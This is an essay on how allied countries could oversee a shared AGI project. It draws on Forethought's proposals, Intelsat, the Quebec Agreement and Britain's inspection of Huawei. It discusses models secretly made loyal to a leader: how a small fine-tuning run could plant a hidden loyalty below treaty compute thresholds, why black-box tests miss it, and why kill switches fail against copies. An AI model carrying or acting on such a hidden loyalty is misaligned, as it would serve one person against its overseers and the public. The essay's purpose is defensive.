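Allied ministries would probably use the project's models, so their governments would naturally want to test the models. The host government would worry about theft and might supply sealed machines that run them without revealing the weights. The allies would then have only black-box access, and black-box tests have mostly failed to uncover planted loyalties. They would also need to know that the host's own ministries used the same model. A domestic auditor could read the model's fingerprint on those ministries' servers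 and publish it. If the host used a different version at home, as it might for good reasons, the allies would at least know that they hadn't tested it.

Resident inspectors would have the best chance of finding a secret loyalty, because they could compare the training data with the finished model and read what staff had told the AI agents to do. They would need to be on the oversight access list, and the host shouldn't be able to veto every candidate an ally proposes.

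Joint approval works best for large training runs, but instilling a secret loyalty takes only a small one. A draft treaty from Forethought requires members to get approval for any run outside the joint project that uses more than 10^27 calculations. By the usual rule of thumb of six calculations per parameter per token, fine-tuning a model with 2 trillion parameters on a million examples of 1,000 tokens each would take about 1.2 × 10^22 calculations, roughly one eighty-thousandth of the threshold. Forethought's rule would achieve its purpose of stopping members from racing, but a rule against tampering would have to cover every change to a model that the project intends to use.

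### The proposal for an "Intelsat for AGI"

In its 2025 paper on AI-enabled coups, Forethought recommended that allied nations oversee any centralized project and suggested that countries could share decisions through an agreement like the one Britain and the United States made over the atomic bomb. It went into more detail in January 2026 in *The International AGI Project Series*. Most of the notes in the series are unfinished, and Forethought doesn't currently plan to continue them.

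Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project with nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are essential to making advanced chips. The project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI, and members would stop training frontier models elsewhere. The proposal is specific enough to check, though the note says its details are almost certainly wrong.

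Only countries could vote, in proportion to their equity. The United States would hold 52%, and the other founders would share 15%. Countries in good standing, meaning those that neither attack members nor train frontier models without permission, would share 10%. The remaining 23% would be for sale to other countries, companies and individuals. The United States could therefore decide most matters alone, but major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes.

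That threshold may protect the allies less than it seems to. If non-voting equity doesn't count towards the total, the American share depends on who buys the rest.

| Equity that carries a vote | US share of the votes |
|---|---|
| All of it | 52% |
| All except the 23% for sale, because companies and individuals have bought it | 67.5% |
| Only the founders' | 77.6% |

In the last two cases the United States could make major decisions without any ally. The proposal, as summarized in the note, prevents this by also requiring the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine. The draft treaty in the note's appendix omits that condition, but a real treaty should include it.

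The major decisions include what limits to place on the model's specification. As an example, the draft says these limits should prevent the AI from being loyal to any single country or person. This is the clearest rule against such loyalties in any proposal for a state project. But the draft gives members no right to examine the training data or audit the models for hidden goals, and its list of major decisions doesn't include the choice of data or auditors. The United States could presumably decide those by simple majority.

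Forethought is more concerned that the United States, as the leading member, might seize the project by taking full control of the data centres after creating AGI. To guard against this, it proposes that the project encrypt the weights, if technically feasible, and give each founder a part, so that unlocking them would require six founders' consent. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all nine countries would have access to kill switches in the data centres.

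Split weights and kill switches would do less against tampering. A company would train the model before anyone split up the weights, so the founders might secure a version that was already loyal to the president. The chips also need decrypted weights to run the model, so the allies would have to know what else was happening on those machines. The kill switches could stop a secretly loyal model once it began to act openly, but not any copies running elsewhere. They would also let one reckless leader shut down systems that hospitals and armies relied on, so it might be wiser to require two leaders to act together.

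### What happened at Intelsat

The proposal is modeled on Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States, which could have built the system alone, signed an interim agreement in 1964 with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. The United States wanted a victory over the Soviet Union in the space race and influence in developing countries.

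The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and under the rules its share could never fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5% from other members, so at least some Europeans had to agree. For some of these, including budgets and contracts, the requirement fell to 8.5% if the members were deadlocked after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia had exactly 8.5% between them, so the Europeans couldn't block such a decision forever. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

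Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and had global coverage by 1969. New agreements in 1973 capped the American vote at 40% and began moving management of the system away from COMSAT, a private company that the US government had created. That transfer lasted until 1979, so for Intelsat's first 15 years the allies had votes while an American company ran the system. A similar arrangement in an AGI project would be poor for detecting a secret loyalty, because the people running the training would be the ones who could plant it.

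Intelsat's history is good evidence that the United States will sometimes share control of an important technology it dominates, and even accept a smaller share later, but it is weaker evidence that this would happen with AGI. Forethought wants an interim treaty for AGI too, with permanent arrangements no later than five years after AGI or 2045, whichever comes first. By then the leading member might need its partners much less. Intelsat always needed other countries' cooperation, because a satellite is of little use without ground stations. Armed forces also built their own satellite systems outside Intelsat, and a president could similarly have a loyal model built in a separate military programme.

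### Britain's say over the atomic bomb

The *Quebec Agreement*, which Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill signed on 19 August 1943, gave the United States and Britain each a veto over the other's use of the atomic bomb against anyone else, a much stronger formal right than a minority vote. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would keep the whole project under review, and its members and their immediate advisers would share all information about it with one another. But the two countries would share information about the design and operation of large plants only when the committee thought it necessary to finish the bomb quickly.

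Britain had to use its right of consent only once. Field Marshal Henry Maitland Wilson told the Combined Policy Committee (1945) on 4 July that his government agreed to the use of the weapon against Japan. *Britain and Hiroshima* (Hymans, 2009) shows how little discussion preceded this. Churchill had initialled the text three days earlier, and the consent would have covered any number of further targets.

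Churchill had consistently refused to inform the cabinet or the chiefs of staff fully about the project. When Sir John Anderson, the minister who ran the British side, asked him to tell more people, Churchill wrote in the margin, "What can they do about it?" Anderson was deeply concerned about the bomb's use, and the ambassador in Washington, Lord Halifax, suggested to the US Secretary of War, on his own initiative, that Japan be given 48 hours' warning. Clement Attlee, who replaced Churchill as prime minister days before the bombing, said he had known "absolutely nothing" about the weapon. Hymans rejects the usual view that Britain as a whole was content to follow the Americans. The value of an ally's veto depends on how the ally decides whether to use it, and in this case Churchill largely made that decision alone.

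After the war Britain lost its rights in two stages. In November 1945 President Truman, British Prime Minister Attlee and the Canadian prime minister declared that they wanted "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. Attlee thought this entitled Britain to American help in building its own plants. Truman replied that the declaration covered only basic science and that nobody had told him otherwise. Congress, which didn't know about the wartime agreement, then passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. In *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, Arneson calls that law the "inhibiting factor" in what the United States would share.

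The Act didn't end the right of consent, which lasted until 7 January 1948. According to Jessup and Arneson's *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large*, senior senators were very disturbed when they learned of it and pressed the administration to end it. The administration did so through an informal arrangement that it didn't think needed Senate approval. A US State Department briefing listed the consent clause among the "embarrassing political provisions" that the new arrangement had removed.

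In December 1950 Truman told Attlee that he wouldn't consider using the bomb without consulting Britain. Attlee asked whether to put this in writing, and Truman said that if a man's word wasn't any good, writing it down wouldn't make it better. His officials had advised him to make no commitment that would restrict the United States. They later asked the British to delete the statement from their minutes, saying that Truman had corrected it. The British deleted it from the copy they sent to Washington but kept it in their own.

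Britain did have uranium ore that the Americans needed. From July 1946 the two countries split new ore equally, and Britain was soon stockpiling far more than it could use while the American programme ran short. This helped bring the Americans back to negotiations in late 1947. Arneson reports that under the 1948 arrangement the United States consistently got most of the ore, and the countries exchanged information in nine agreed areas. Control of a scarce supply can thus help an ally get its partner to negotiate, but Britain still lost its veto.

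A treaty on AGI could avoid some of these mistakes. It should be public and have the legislature's approval, so that a later Congress isn't alarmed to discover it. It should also list exactly what inspectors may see, because the stronger country will interpret a phrase such as "full cooperation" to suit itself.

### Inspecting Huawei's code

Britain has more recent experience of inspecting technology that it didn't control and didn't fully trust. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury in November 2010 to examine the Chinese company's telecommunications equipment before and during its use in British networks. Huawei owned the centre and paid for it, but the staff needed the same security clearance as British intelligence officers. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, chaired an oversight board, with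 a Huawei executive as deputy chair. Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters every year.

In 2018, the centre's 38 staff completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British network operators. Yet in its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019), the HCSEC Oversight Board could give only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risks in the long term. The board blamed poor engineering for the defects and did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused them.

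One of the main difficulties was that the inspectors couldn't tell whether they were reading the right code. Programmers write readable source code, and a build process turns it into the binary that the equipment runs. Inspecting the source is of limited use if the binary was built from different code. The board had always wanted the centre to rebuild products from source and show that the results were equivalent to what Huawei had supplied. Eight years after the centre opened, Huawei had provided four products for this test, and the inspectors hadn't finished validating them. They had managed a repeatable build of one, a piece of broadband equipment, but no British operator could use that version. The underlying problem was that Huawei's build process was too disorderly to repeat reliably.

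Compliance with the standard then improved. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) reports that eight product builds met it in 2020, and that Huawei had promised to extend this to all official releases of the network products it sold to British operators. But the inspectors saw no overall improvement in the quality of the software.

The inspected company could also make the work harder without openly refusing anything. In 2020, hardware arrived late for six of the centre's nine requests. The letter that gave the centre's director authority over money and staff expired that December, and Huawei was slow to replace it. A contractual matter also limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products to examine. The HCSEC Oversight Board didn't think the late deliveries or the expired letter had compromised the centre's work, but it insisted that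 the NCSC alone must choose the products.

Like HCSEC, allied inspectors of an AGI project would have to confirm that what they read matches what is in use, but they would be comparing training records with weights instead of source code with a binary. If the project can't repeat its own training exactly, they might be unable to confirm this, as HCSEC was for its first eight years. They should therefore insist on repeatable training before the first major run, when it is easiest to arrange. The HCSEC Oversight Board pointed out that linking source code to a binary does not show whether the code is secure. Similarly, even a perfect match between a model and its training records would not show where the model's loyalties lie.

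Britain also had leverage over Huawei that it would lack over a superpower's AGI project. Huawei wanted to sell equipment, and the government could tell operators not to buy it. In July 2020, after new American sanctions made the government doubt that the centre could still provide enough assurance about some products, it did so and decided to remove Huawei from Britain's 5G networks by 2027. Operators could buy from other suppliers instead, but if one project made all the frontier models, an ally that rejected them might have to do without.

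### Spies, dependence and collusion

Allied inspectors could include spies, an objection that the Manhattan Project gives some support. Klaus Fuchs, the Soviet spy at Los Alamos, came there with the British mission. Forethought accepts that involving more countries could make security harder. But Fuchs helped to design the weapon, whereas inspectors would need just read-only access at the project's own site. Eight allies could also share one team of a dozen people from at least four countries. This would add few people to a project with thousands of cleared staff, and no single government could tell the team to ignore a finding.

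The allies' dependence on the host country is harder to deal with. Most of the likely inspectors come from countries that rely on American military protection, and their leaders may not want to accuse the president of corrupting the project's models. Forethought thinks the United States also depends on its allies, since the Dutch, for example, could threaten to withhold the machines that print advanced chips. It suggests that the other countries form a coalition before they negotiate with Washington. Threatening to withhold supplies might win inspection rights at the start, but an ally would hesitate to carry out the threat just because an audit looked suspicious. Requiring inspectors to publish a short finding on every model would help, because no allied government would then have to decide whether to speak up.

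A president might also collude with an allied prime minister, offering privileged access to the models, or a secret loyalty that served them both, in return for a clean report. Churchill's handling of the atomic bomb shows how easily one leader can keep such an arrangement from his own colleagues. The inspectors should therefore report to legislators in several countries, including opposition members, as well as to the host's legislature. Publishing their reports needn't expose much sensitive information. The Huawei board, which included a company executive, unanimously approved detailed public reports and, in the years covered here, saw no need for a confidential annex.

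### If the host withdraws

A host with a large lead might expel the inspectors. It wouldn't need to leave the treaty, since a security order could have the same effect. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order to Anthropic cut off foreign users within hours.

Domestic law could discourage a president from expelling the inspectors. If Congress imposed a 60-day delay on new models, it could also require a statement from the allied team before the delay could end. A president who sent the inspectors home would then have to override the delay and explain why. The allies couldn't force him to let the inspectors back in, but Congress would know that he had removed them.

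Shared keys and kill switches could also delay the host somewhat, if the allies received them before the host was far ahead. A host that lost access to the stored weights might need months to train a replacement, unless it had kept a secret copy.
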